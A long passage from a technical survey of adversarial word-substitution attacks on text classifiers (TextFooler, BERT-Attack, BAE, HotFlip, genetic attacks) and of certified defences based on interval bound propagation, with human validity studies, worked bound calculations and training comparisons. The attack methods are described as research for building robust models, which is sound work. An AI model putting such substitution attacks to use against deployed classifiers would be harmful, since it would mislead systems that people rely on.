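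The formula treats the substitutions within a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that it therefore overestimates the share of valid texts, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one separately. But valid substitutions may cluster in certain texts, which would make the estimate too low. If a quarter of the texts contained only valid substitutions and the rest contained none, a quarter of the texts would be valid however many words the attack changed. The exact percentages are uncertain, but the low ratings for single words do not depend on the formula.

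A more recent attack, which used a masked language model to replace words and could also delete them, did no better. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a manual evaluation in which 7% of the attack's texts kept their original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. Nearly all the texts in this sample targeted a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which may have made more drastic changes necessary.

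### Judgements of labels and naturalness

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), recruited 378 adults, about half of them through a paid survey platform. The participants read original reviews and adversarial versions produced by nine attacks, without knowing which was which. They marked each text as positive or negative and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They correctly labelled 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the adversarial texts. They thought a computer had altered 21.4% of the originals and 60.3% of the adversarial texts.

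The table below shows these results alongside Hauser and colleagues' ratings for the four attacks that both studies covered. The meaning column comes from Hauser and colleagues, who used news articles and Yelp reviews. The last two columns come from Dyrmishi and colleagues, who used only reviews.

| Attack | Source of substitutes | Substitutions with a meaning score above 5 out of 7, in context | Texts that readers labelled correctly | Texts that readers thought a computer had altered |
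|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 24% | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 13% | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 7% | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | Masked language model | 3% | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Both studies ranked the attacks in the same order, but labels survived far more often than exact meanings. Most of TextFooler's substitutions did not preserve meaning, yet readers labelled its texts almost as accurately as the originals. Of the four attacks, BAE produced the texts that readers found least suspicious, but readers were barely better than chance at identifying their original labels, since a language model can choose a word that reads naturally but reverses the label.

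The most relevant result for certified training comes from a faster version of the genetic attack, which also uses counter-fitted neighbours and which Dyrmishi and colleagues credit to Jia and colleagues. Readers labelled 84.2% of its texts correctly, which was not significantly different from the 88.8% for originals. Each participant labelled five adversarial texts, giving about 210 judgements per attack and a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, so the true drop in accuracy could be anything from zero to nearly ten points. Jia and colleagues did not test their own substitution sets on readers. They relied on a check by Alzantot and colleagues, which had 20 participants and covered a scheme with different rules on repeated substitutions.

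Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words. Substitutions may be less likely to change the label of a longer text, because a long review usually expresses its verdict several times. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested five attacks that use only the classifier's label, not its probabilities. For each attack, ten volunteers labelled 50 adversarial texts from MR, whose sentences average 20 words, and 50 from the longer reviews in IMDB. The volunteers' accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 70.4% on MR. On IMDB it was between 86.9% and 90.6% for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth, which had changed about 20% of the words. GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of the original MR sentences correctly, but only 61% to 66% of the altered ones from a similar test with fewer queries.

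In nearly all of these studies, readers saw only texts that had already fooled a classifier. An attack tries many versions of a text and keeps one that changes the classifier's answer, which favours versions whose correct label has changed. Invalid texts are therefore probably more common among successful attacks than in the whole perturbation set. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) selected even more strongly in *Adversarial GLUE*, keeping only texts that fooled three different models. Their collection covered several language tasks and also included changes to whole sentences. At least four of five annotators agreed on the original label for only about 10% of the generated texts.

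*Double Perturbation* (2021) comes closer to measuring the effect of a single ordinary substitution. Annotators labelled texts before and after one synonym swap, and their labels stayed the same for 85% of original texts and 71% of texts that an attack had already modified. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that word substitutions people made to fool a classifier preserved sentiment less well than those of automatic attacks and looked about equally natural.

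### Attack results with invalid substitutes

An invalid substitution can make a classifier look fragile even when the classifier is right to change its answer. In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler replaced "beautifully articulated" with "terribly jointed", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. This counts as an error in an attack test, although many readers would also find the new sentence less favourable.

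Suppose an attack lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 18%, so that it succeeds on 72% of all test texts. If readers reject the original label for 14% of these successes, as they did for TextFooler, then those cases, about 10% of all test texts, don't show that the classifier fails on a valid substitution. Counting only valid substitutions, accuracy under attack could be as high as 28%. It could also still be 18%, because the classifier might fail on other valid versions of the same texts. Readers also mislabel some original texts, so not every disagreement is caused by the substitution.

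Stricter filters give fewer but better adversarial texts. Morris and colleagues used their workers' ratings to raise TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and they added a grammar checker. The average rating for preserved meaning on IMDB rose from 3.41 to 4.06, while the attack's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9%. On MR, workers' accuracy at telling real sentences from altered ones fell from 69.2% to 58.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews.

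Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also exclude many substitutions that their own workers accepted. With minimum similarities of 0.7 for words and 0.85 for sentences, they still found errors on 22.5% of AG News articles and 42.6% of Yelp reviews.

### Certificates over sets that are too wide or too narrow

Invalid substitutes do less damage to certificates. Let V(x) be the texts in the perturbation set B(x) whose correct label matches the original's. Since V(x) is part of B(x), a proof that covers B(x) also covers V(x):

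certified accuracy on B ≤ robust accuracy on B ≤ robust accuracy on V

Certified accuracy is therefore still a lower bound on robustness to the valid texts, even if the set contains some bad substitutes. Attack accuracy is no longer an upper bound, because the misclassified text that the attack found may lie outside V(x).

However, if the wider set allows "bad" as a substitute for "good", a certificate for "The film was good" also proves that the classifier will label "The film was bad" as positive. Certified training on such a set pushes the network to treat the two words alike, which can reduce its accuracy on ordinary texts.

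Jia and colleagues calculated that chains of neighbours link 19,122 words, including "good" and "terrible", so this problem can't be confined to a few careless entries. Replacing the adjective in "The film was good" with a neighbour, then with a neighbour of that word, and so on, eventually produces "The film was terrible". If every sentence along the way has a definite label, the correct label must change at some step. A classifier that was robust on every sentence in the chain would give the first and last the same label, so it would get one of them wrong. The language-model filter may break some chains, and a certificate for one text covers only the neighbours of its own words. But when the sets link words in this way, no classifier can be both robust on every possible text and perfectly accurate.

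A set that is too narrow makes a certificate easier to obtain but less informative. In the same calculation, 24,389 of the 50,000 words had no neighbours. A text made up entirely of such words has no altered versions, so certifying it shows only that the classifier labels the original correctly.

A network can also learn to rely on these gaps during training. Jia and colleagues allowed no substitutes for words outside the 50,000-word vocabulary, which strongly favoured predictions based on those words. Such predictions would have raised certified accuracy without making the network robust to real rewording, so they deleted those words from the reviews. They kept the words inside the vocabulary that had no neighbours, and the network could still rely on these.

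## How interval bound propagation certifies and trains a classifier

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes lower and upper bounds on the values in each layer of the network, from the word vectors to the logits. If the final bounds allow only the correct label, the classifier is robust on that text. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham et al. (2018) developed a reliable way to train image classifiers with these bounds. Jia et al. and Huang et al. adapted it to text, where the attacker replaces words with others from a list instead of changing each pixel slightly.

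### Boxes around the word vectors

Let φ(w) be the vector of word w, and φ(w)ⱼ its j-th coordinate. For each position i in the text, IBP finds the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the allowed words:

ℓᵢⱼ = min { φ(w)ⱼ : w ∈ S(x, i) }  and  uᵢⱼ = max { φ(w)ⱼ : w ∈ S(x, i) }

These limits define the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. Since the choices at different positions are independent, one box per position covers the whole perturbation set. With eight alternatives for each of 33 words, a review has more than 10³¹ possible versions, but computing the boxes requires only 33 × 9 × 300 = 89,100 numbers.

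### Passing the limits through the layers

An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and adds a constant. Its output is largest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half its width. The new midpoint and radius are then

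μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

where W is the table of weights, b holds the constants, and |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The new limits are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. Convolutions and averages of word vectors are also affine, so the same rule applies to them.

Between affine layers, a network applies an activation function to each number. The common ones never decrease as their input rises, so IBP only has to apply the function to the interval's two limits. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns the interval [−0.15, 0.85] into [0, 0.85].

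These two rules are enough for simple feedforward and convolutional networks. Jia and colleagues added rules for products and softmax so that they could also certify LSTMs and networks with attention. An LSTM multiplies some of its values to control how much information it keeps from earlier words. The smallest and largest products of two intervals occur at their end points. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], multiplying the end points gives −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the product lies in [−4, 8]. Attention layers often use dot products to score how relevant one word is to another. A dot product is a sum of products, so its lower and upper limits are the sums of the products' lower and upper limits.

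Softmax turns the attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. The weight of word c is largest when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits:

u′(c) = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ exp(ℓⱼ)), with the sum over all j ≠ c

Swapping ℓ and u gives the lower limit. If two words both have scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The weights cannot both be 0.73, because they add up to one. But IBP passes on only the two separate intervals, so the limits for the next layer have to allow for this impossible case. IBP loses this kind of information throughout the network, because it records the range of each value but not how the values depend on one another.

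### From logits to a verdict

The worst case within the final limits gives the correct class its lowest possible logit and every other class its highest. If y is the correct class, the worst-case margin is

ℓ_y − max { u_k : k ≠ y }

A positive result is a certificate. Each rule's limits contain all possible values, so no allowed text can have a smaller margin than this result.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the last step by calculating limits on the difference between two logits instead of on each logit separately. Suppose the last hidden value h lies in [1, 3], the correct logit is 2h and the wrong one is h. The separate limits are [2, 6] and [1, 3], which give a worst-case margin of 2 − 3 = −1. The difference is 2h − h = h, which is never below 1, so the direct calculation certifies the prediction. This change improved results slightly but consistently in their image experiments.

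The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 film reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews and network.

### A worked example

An example text is "good film", whose correct label is positive. The attacker may replace "good" with "fine" or "great", and "film" with "movie". The classifier averages the two word vectors to get (a, b), calculates the score 2a + b − 1.1, and outputs "positive" if the score is above zero.

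| Position | Word | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Twice the first plus the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 | fine | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | great | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | film | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | movie | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The box for the first position is [0.6, 1.2] by [0.0, 0.4], and the box for the second is [0.2, 0.3] by [0.3, 0.5]. Averaging them puts a in [0.4, 0.75] and b in [0.15, 0.45]. Both weights in the score are positive, so the score's lower limit is 2 × 0.4 + 0.15 − 1.1 = −0.15. Because this limit is negative, IBP cannot certify the text.

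The classifier is nevertheless robust. With either noun, it scores 0.45 for "good", 0.15 for "fine" and 0.55 for "great", so the true minimum over the six texts is 0.15. The box for the first position contains the point (0.6, 0.0), which combines the first coordinate of "fine" with the second coordinate of "great". The other box contains (0.2, 0.3), which combines one coordinate of "film" with one of "movie". No word has either vector, but these two points produce the bound of −0.15.

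Applying the linear part of the score to each word before averaging removes the error. The last column of the table shows the resulting values, which lie in [1.6, 2.4] for the first position and equal 0.9 for the second. Averaging them gives [1.25, 1.65], and subtracting 1.1 gives [0.15, 0.55], which is the true range. The order of averaging and the linear map greatly affects the limits, even though it doesn't change the score of any single text.

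### The learned word layer

Jia and colleagues built this change of order into their networks. They pass each GloVe vector through an extra layer before any words interact:

φ(w) = ReLU(g(φ_pre(w)))

Here φ_pre(w) is the fixed GloVe vector and g is an affine map that the network learns. The method runs every allowed word through this layer, then draws the box around the outputs. A program can do this exactly for any calculation on a single word, because each position has only a few options. Once a layer combines several words, there are too many combinations to try them all.

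In the worked example, the map produces a single number per word, so each end of the interval is the value of an actual word. In practice, a word layer's output has many coordinates, and its box can still contain vectors that belong to no word. How much the layer helps therefore depends on training, which can adjust g until the substitutes' vectors nearly fill their box.

To test the layer, Jia and colleagues also trained convolutional networks without it, using the GloVe vectors directly. In a second variant, they kept the layer but drew the boxes around the GloVe vectors and passed the intervals through it. Neither version got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the development reviews, compared with 72.5% for their usual method. The second variant can represent the same functions as the full method, so its lower accuracy comes from drawing the boxes before the layer instead of after it.

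They also compared the boxes before and after the word layer, dividing the width in each coordinate by that coordinate's spread over the vocabulary so that shrinking all the vectors would not by itself make a box count as narrower. After certified training, the box was narrower than the GloVe box for 78.2% of words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training, which is little better than chance.

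### A limit on the number of substitutions

The boxes allow every word to change at once. Even if the attacker may change only one word, that word could be in any position, so every position keeps its full box. A stricter limit on substitutions therefore doesn't tighten plain interval bounds. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained an LSTM with IBP on film-review sentences, and these bounds certified 78.2% of the test texts whether the limit was one substitution or six.

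Huang and colleagues replaced the boxes at the input with a shape that does depend on the limit δ. They join the vectors of all the words in a text into one long vector x₀. Let p₁ to p_M be the vectors of all texts that differ from the original by one substitution. The smallest convex shape that contains x₀ and these M points, which they call a simplex, covers every text with at most one change. For a larger limit, they stretch this shape away from x₀ by a factor of δ, which moves each corner to

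zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀)

To see why the stretched shape covers every text with up to δ changes, take a text with k substitutions at different positions, where k ≤ δ. Number these substitutions 1 to k. Each one alters only the coordinates of its own word, so their effects add up:

x = x₀ + (p₁ − x₀) + … + (p_k − x₀)

By the definition of the corners, each difference pₘ − x₀ equals (zₘ − x₀)/δ. Substituting this gives

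x = (1 − k/δ) x₀ + (1/δ) z₁ + … + (1/δ) z_k

The weights are nonnegative and add up to one, so x is a weighted average of the corners and lies inside the shape. Without the stretching, each of the k changes would need a weight of one, and the total would exceed one.

The shape has M + 1 corners for any δ. On SST, it has about 50 corners for a sentence that has up to 5,136 versions when at most three words can be replaced with synonyms. An affine function on the shape takes its smallest and largest values at corners, and an activation function that never decreases preserves the order of those values. Huang and colleagues therefore run each corner through the first layer and take the minimum and maximum of each output. From the second layer on, they use the ordinary interval rules.

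For "good film" with one allowed change, the corners are the original text and its three one-word variants. The lowest score among them is 0.15, so the text gets a certificate. With two allowed changes, the corner for "fine film" moves to a point whose first word has the vector (0.2, 0.6), twice as far from "good" as "fine" is. The score there is −0.15, so the text loses its certificate, although the true minimum is still 0.15. The stretched shape includes points where the attacker has in effect made the same substitution twice.

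The simplex is not always tighter than separate limits for each position. Suppose a value in the first layer depends on five words, each of which can lower it by 0.1, and the attacker may change three. Separate limits allow a drop of 0.5, while the simplex gives the exact answer, 0.3. But if one word can lower the value by 0.4 and the other four by 0.025 each, separate limits still allow 0.5, while the simplex allows 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Both bounds are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the tighter one.

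The simplex also restricts only the first layer. For a 20-word sentence, a convolution over five-word windows produces 16 outputs per filter, and one substitution can affect at most five of them. The interval rules for the next layer let all 16 take their worst values at the same time, as if the attacker could make a separate change for each window.

In the same 2020 paper, Xu and colleagues apply the limit at the end of the calculation. They first derive a linear function of the word vectors that never exceeds the network's margin. Let cᵢ(w) be the contribution of word w at position i to this function, and let g(i, j) be the lowest total over the first i words after j substitutions. Then

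g(i, j) = min { g(i−1, j) + cᵢ(wᵢ), g(i−1, j−1) + min cᵢ(w′) }

where wᵢ is the original word and w′ ranges over its substitutes. The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. Starting from the constant term and working through the text gives the exact minimum of the linear function for any limit. For "good film" with two changes, it gives 0.15. A network's margin is usually not linear, however, so the result can still be too low if the linear function is far below the margin.

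A simplex is also smaller when the substitutes have similar vectors. Huang and colleagues replaced their GloVe vectors with counter-fitted ones, which place synonyms close together. When the network was trained ordinarily and one change was allowed, the number of SST texts that IBP could certify rose by as much as 33.2%, while clean accuracy fell slightly. Their substitutes and some of the word pairs used for counter-fitting came from the paraphrase database PPDB, so the gain might be smaller with substitutes from another source.

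### The training loss

Certified training uses the same limits to change the network's weights. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) · f(x) + κ · U(x)

summed over the training texts. Here f(x) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered text and U(x) is the loss for the worst-case logits from IBP. The loss falls as the margin grows, so U(x) is at least as large as the loss on any allowed version. The number κ sets the balance between the two terms.

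For a positive text with score s, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ). In the worked example with boxes around the original vectors, this loss is 0.49 for the unaltered text, 0.62 for the worst allowed text and 0.77 for the IBP limit. With κ at 0.8, the value Jia et al. used for IMDB, the training loss is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.77 = 0.72. Training can lower it by raising the scores of all six texts or by reducing the gap between 0.62 and 0.77, which comes entirely from the boxes. Gowal et al. and Huang et al. instead use κ for the weight of the ordinary loss, and their final settings give the IBP term a weight of 0.5 and 0.75 respectively.

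Jia and colleagues trained on all of each word's listed neighbours, of which there were at most eight, and applied the language-model filter only when testing. The training boxes are therefore at least as wide as those at test time, and the network cannot be tuned to just the substitutions the filter allows. Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

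A network can also narrow its intervals by ignoring the text. In the first study in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, every LSTM and GRU (a similar recurrent network) that Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained with IBP gave all IMDB reviews the same label, which was correct for 47.4% of them. In one test, which put neutral text of unlimited length before each review, one of these networks had a higher certified accuracy than a convolutional network, 47.4% against 39.1%. No substitution can change a constant answer, so a certified accuracy near the share of the largest class is not evidence that a network has learned the task.

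### Widening the intervals gradually

Training with full-sized boxes from the start tends to work badly. Gowal and colleagues begin with single points and widen them slowly. For text, Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the original word's vector by a factor ε:

ℓᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ)  and  uᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε(uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ)

At ε = 0 only the original text remains, and at ε = 1 the boxes have their full size. In the worked example, the lower limit on the score falls from 0.45 at ε = 0 to 0.15 at ε = 0.5 and −0.15 at ε = 1. The positive limit at ε = 0.5 does not certify the classifier against the substitutions, because the shrunken box around "good" contains neither "fine" nor "great".

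On IMDB, Jia and colleagues raised ε from 0 to 1 in equal steps over 20 or 40 passes through the training data, depending on the network. They raised κ from 0 to its final value over the same period, then kept training with both at their final values. To see which part of the schedule matters, they also trained networks with one or both numbers fixed at their final values throughout. The table gives certified accuracy on 1,000 development reviews. The bag-of-words network averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order.

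| Network | ε and κ both rise | ε fixed, κ rises | ε rises, κ fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional | 72.5% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

Widening the boxes gradually gave better results in every comparison, but the gain was much larger when κ also rose during training. With κ rising, gradual widening added 22 points for the bag-of-words network and 19 for the LSTM. With κ fixed, it added only 3.5 points and 1 point respectively, and a one-point difference on 1,000 reviews could easily be chance. Raising κ slowly was unnecessary for all three networks.

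Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, explain why wide intervals cause trouble early on. Before training, the weights are random, and each layer with ReLU multiplies the average width of the intervals by about

(n/2) · E|W|

where n is the number of inputs and E|W| is the average size of a weight. With a common way of choosing the initial weights, this factor equals √n/4. It is about 4.3 for a layer with 300 inputs, so three such layers widen the intervals about 80-fold. In the largest layer of their image networks, which has 32,768 inputs, the factor is 45. A slow schedule gives the weights time to adjust while the limits are still informative.

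Shi and colleagues also found that IBP training switches off too many ReLU units. A unit whose input is always negative outputs zero, so its interval has zero width. Minimising the loss therefore tends to produce such units, even though they contribute nothing to the classification. Shorter training schedules made this worse. They chose smaller initial weights that make the widening factor equal to one, normalised the values in every layer and, early in training, penalised wide intervals and inactive units. On a standard image benchmark, they needed 160 passes through the data, where earlier methods had used hundreds or thousands, and certified slightly more images.

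The schedule still affects results in recent work on text. Xie and Alanwar's first study also included Mamba, a newer type of recurrent network. After IBP training, these networks lost their certificates when unlimited neutral text preceded the review. In a second study with a gradual schedule modelled on Jia and colleagues', Mamba kept 78.5% of its certificates, so the researchers attribute part of the earlier failure to the schedule.

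### Why training tightens the bounds

IBP certifies almost nothing on an ordinarily trained network. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on IMDB, it certified no reviews for these networks, though they still classified about 50% correctly under attack. After certified training, IBP's limits on the error rate are often close to exact. Gowal and colleagues checked image classifiers for three datasets with an exact solver and found that IBP overestimated the error rate only slightly in most cases. On handwritten digits with large changes to the pixels, IBP gave an upper limit of 8.21%, and the solver lowered it to 8.05%. The largest gap was on small colour photographs with small changes, where the solver lowered the limit from 55.88% to 49.98%.

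The reason for the improvement is easiest to see in a network without activation functions. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ can each vary by 1 in either direction. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second adds the two results. The output is 2x₁, so it can vary by 2 in either direction. IBP gives each first-layer value a radius of 2 and the output a radius of 4, because it does not account for the two contributions of x₂ canceling.

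Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, generalize this to any two weight matrices. If every input has radius ε, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP calculates |W₂||W₁|ε. They call the true radius divided by the IBP radius the tightness, which is 0.5 in this example and 1 when IBP is exact. IBP is exact only if, for each pair of input and output, all paths through the hidden layer have the same sign. With random initial weights, tightness falls roughly as one over the square root of the hidden layer's width, reaching about 0.056 at 500 units.

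Certified training penalises the IBP radius. Paths that cancel each other widen the intervals without contributing to the output, so training can lower the loss by removing them. Mao and colleagues proved, for networks without activation functions and under several conditions on the weights, that reducing the extra loss from the intervals does not reduce tightness. Their experiments with ReLU networks on colour photographs are consistent with this. At the larger of two perturbation sizes, average tightness was 0.007 after adversarial training and 0.977 after IBP training.

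Removing these cancellations limits what the network can compute. For IBP bounds to be exact in a two-layer network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs, no activation functions and no zero weights, only 199 of the 10,000 signs in its overall input-output matrix can be chosen freely. In the same experiment, clean accuracy was 69.3% after adversarial training but 42.2% after IBP training. This suggests that some of the accuracy loss comes from making the network easy to certify rather than from making it robust.

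Later methods try to reduce this drawback. During training, SABR passes only a small box around a damaging input through the network. The resulting loss is no longer a proved upper bound, but a sound verifier can still certify the finished network. In a comparison by Mao and colleagues at the smaller perturbation size, SABR's bounds were less tight than those from IBP training (0.182 against 0.803), but its clean accuracy was higher (75.6% against 63.0%), as was its certified accuracy (57.7% against 51.3%). A network can therefore reach good certified accuracy without very tight interval bounds if a more precise verifier is available after training.

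Data augmentation does not penalise wide intervals, so IBP is likely to underestimate the robustness of networks trained this way. Gowal and colleagues point out that training with the bounds of one verification method can make a network easy to certify with only that method. To compare training methods fairly, they used the exact solver instead of IBP for these three datasets. The solver was too slow for the larger networks used on a fourth dataset, so they used IBP alone there.

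## Controlled comparisons of data augmentation, adversarial training and interval training

Two experiments from 2019 trained the same networks by different methods and tested them on the same substitutions. Jia and colleagues compared ordinary training, data augmentation and IBP training on long film reviews and on pairs of short sentences. Huang and colleagues also included adversarial training in their comparison, and used texts with few enough substituted versions to check them all. IBP training gave the highest robust accuracy in both experiments, but its lead over the next best method ranged from about two percentage points to almost fifty.

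### Film reviews and sentence pairs

On IMDB, Jia and colleagues trained a bag-of-words network, a convolutional network and an LSTM. On SNLI, where the classifier decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither, they trained a bag-of-words network and a network with attention. The attacker could change only the second sentence. For data augmentation, they used four randomly altered copies of each training text. They left out adversarial training because a search at every training step would have been too slow.

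Accuracy under a 40-generation genetic attack gave an upper bound on each network's robust accuracy, and the accuracy certified by IBP gave a lower bound. The tests covered 1,000 random IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test pairs. Each cell below gives attack accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent.

| Texts | Network | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | IBP training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
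| IMDB | Bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB | Convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB | LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI | Bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI | Attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The two bounds on robust accuracy are at most 2.3 points apart for the IBP-trained networks, but at least 31 points apart for the networks trained with augmentation. The bounds therefore give almost the exact robust accuracy of the IBP-trained networks.

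Four copies per text is an arbitrary number, so Jia and colleagues also trained the convolutional network for IMDB with between one and 64 copies. Accuracy under attack rose somewhat with augmentation but stayed far below the level reached with IBP training.

The training methods also differed in how many words the attack had to change. Against the normally trained network, some successful attacks changed one or two words and others changed 15 or more. Augmentation did not prevent the errors that took many word changes to cause. After IBP training, the attack either succeeded with a couple of changes or failed.

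### Short texts with every version checked

Huang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on SST sentences and AG News articles. On SST, they allowed up to three changes, either synonym substitutions for a word-level network or typing errors for a character-level network. On AG News, they allowed up to two typing errors. For data augmentation, they trained the network on each original text and a randomly altered version, weighted equally. For adversarial training, they used HotFlip to choose the altered version.

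They then ran each network on every allowed version of every test text, up to 260,282 versions for a news article. This gives the exact robust accuracy, which does not depend on the strength of an attack or the tightness of a bound. The table lists it alongside clean accuracy and accuracy under HotFlip, all in per cent.

| Texts and allowed changes | Accuracy | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Adversarial training | IBP training |
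|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, three typing errors | Clean | 79.8 | 79.8 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| SST, three typing errors | Under HotFlip | 36.5 | 37.8 | 74.9 | 73.1 |
| SST, three typing errors | Exact robust | 10.3 | 13.7 | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST, three synonyms | Clean | 84.8 | 85.4 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| SST, three synonyms | Under HotFlip | 71.3 | 72.7 | 76.8 | 77.2 |
| SST, three synonyms | Exact robust | 69.8 | 71.6 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
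| AG News, two typing errors | Clean | 89.5 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.6 |
| AG News, two typing errors | Under HotFlip | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| AG News, two typing errors | Exact robust | 65.1 | 72.0 | 81.6 | 87.1 |

With typing errors on SST, the adversarially trained network scored highest under HotFlip, at 74.9%, but a full check of every allowed combination of errors showed that only 25.8% of the sentences were safe. The network had learned to resist the errors HotFlip finds but remained vulnerable to many others. For example, HotFlip missed "sern" for "seen" in "you've seen them a million times", which the full check found.

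The same comparison is much closer with synonyms. IBP training led adversarial training by 1.9 points, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, and a different random seed might change a gap of that size.

### Scores that favour one training method

IBP certification tends to give higher scores to networks trained with IBP, so the convolutional networks' certified accuracies on IMDB, 0.3% with data augmentation and 74.2% with IBP training, are weak evidence by themselves of a difference in robustness. The genetic attack doesn't have this bias, because every successful attack is a real error regardless of the bounds. It shows that the network trained with augmentation is robust on at most 35.2% of the test reviews, while the IBP-trained network is certified robust on 74.2%. The true difference on these reviews is therefore at least 39 points. The same calculation gives IBP training a minimum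 lead of 34 points for the bag-of-words network and 30 for the LSTM. On SNLI, the minimum leads are only 4.2 points for the bag-of-words network and 1.6 for the network with attention.

Huang and colleagues did not use IBP to calculate their exact figures, and IBP training still came first in all three settings. If anything, their results show the opposite bias, because accuracy under HotFlip favoured the network trained against HotFlip and ranked it above a network that was almost three times as robust.

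Both tests still give all the methods an advantage, because the methods were trained on the same kinds of changes that the tests allowed. A real attacker may use other words.

### Long texts, typing errors and synonyms

Random copies are a poor guide to the worst case when many small changes can add up. Suppose a review has a margin of 1.0 and 30 words that can change, each with one substitute that lowers the margin by 0.05 and another that raises it by 0.05. An attacker who picks the harmful substitute for every word lowers the margin by 1.5, to −0.5, and the classifier fails. In a random copy, the rises and falls mostly cancel. The typical change is only about 0.22, and fewer than one copy in a million has a negative margin.

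Random copies of this review would almost never produce the error, so training a network on them would do little to correct it. IBP adds up the worst effect of every word, so it finds the margin of −0.5 at once. With three changeable words instead of 30, there are only 27 versions, and four random copies have a 14% chance of including the worst one. The harm an attacker can do grows in proportion to the number of changeable words, while the typical random change grows only with the square root of that number.

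The experiments also differ in how much the attacks lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks. On SST, three synonym substitutions lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 69.8%, so a defence could recover at most 15 points unless it also raised clean accuracy. Augmentation recovered 12% of that loss and IBP training 45%. Three typing errors lowered accuracy by 69.5 points, of which augmentation recovered 5% and IBP training 90%.

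Typing errors probably do more damage than synonym substitutions because characters on neighbouring keys don't start with similar vectors. Huang and colleagues gave each character a random vector, whereas synonyms usually have similar GloVe vectors before training begins. An SST sentence also has more versions with one typing error (up to 206) than with one synonym substitution (up to 49).

Much of the difference between IMDB and SNLI is also explained by how fragile the networks were before augmentation. Augmentation raised accuracy under attack by similar amounts, 27 points for the convolutional network on IMDB and 28 for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. But the ordinary networks started at about 8% on IMDB and 40% on SNLI, so far more errors remained on IMDB.

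Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, attribute a similar pattern to text length. Their IMDB reviews averaged 255 words and their AG News articles 43. They trained convolutional networks on texts in which every word was replaced by a random synonym. At test time, they made several copies of each text, replaced the words in the same way, and averaged the predictions. Under their strongest attack, accuracy was 13.3% on IMDB and 51.7% on AG News. But length cannot be the whole explanation, because a bag-of-words network trained this way reached only 27.8% on SNLI, where the sentences are short, perhaps because a single word can decide the label of a short sentence pair.

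### Confidence before the attack

Jia and colleagues measured how confident the convolutional network had been, before the attack, on the examples that the attack caused it to misclassify. Its confidence had been over 70% in 92% of these errors after ordinary training, 87% after augmentation and only 14% after IBP training.

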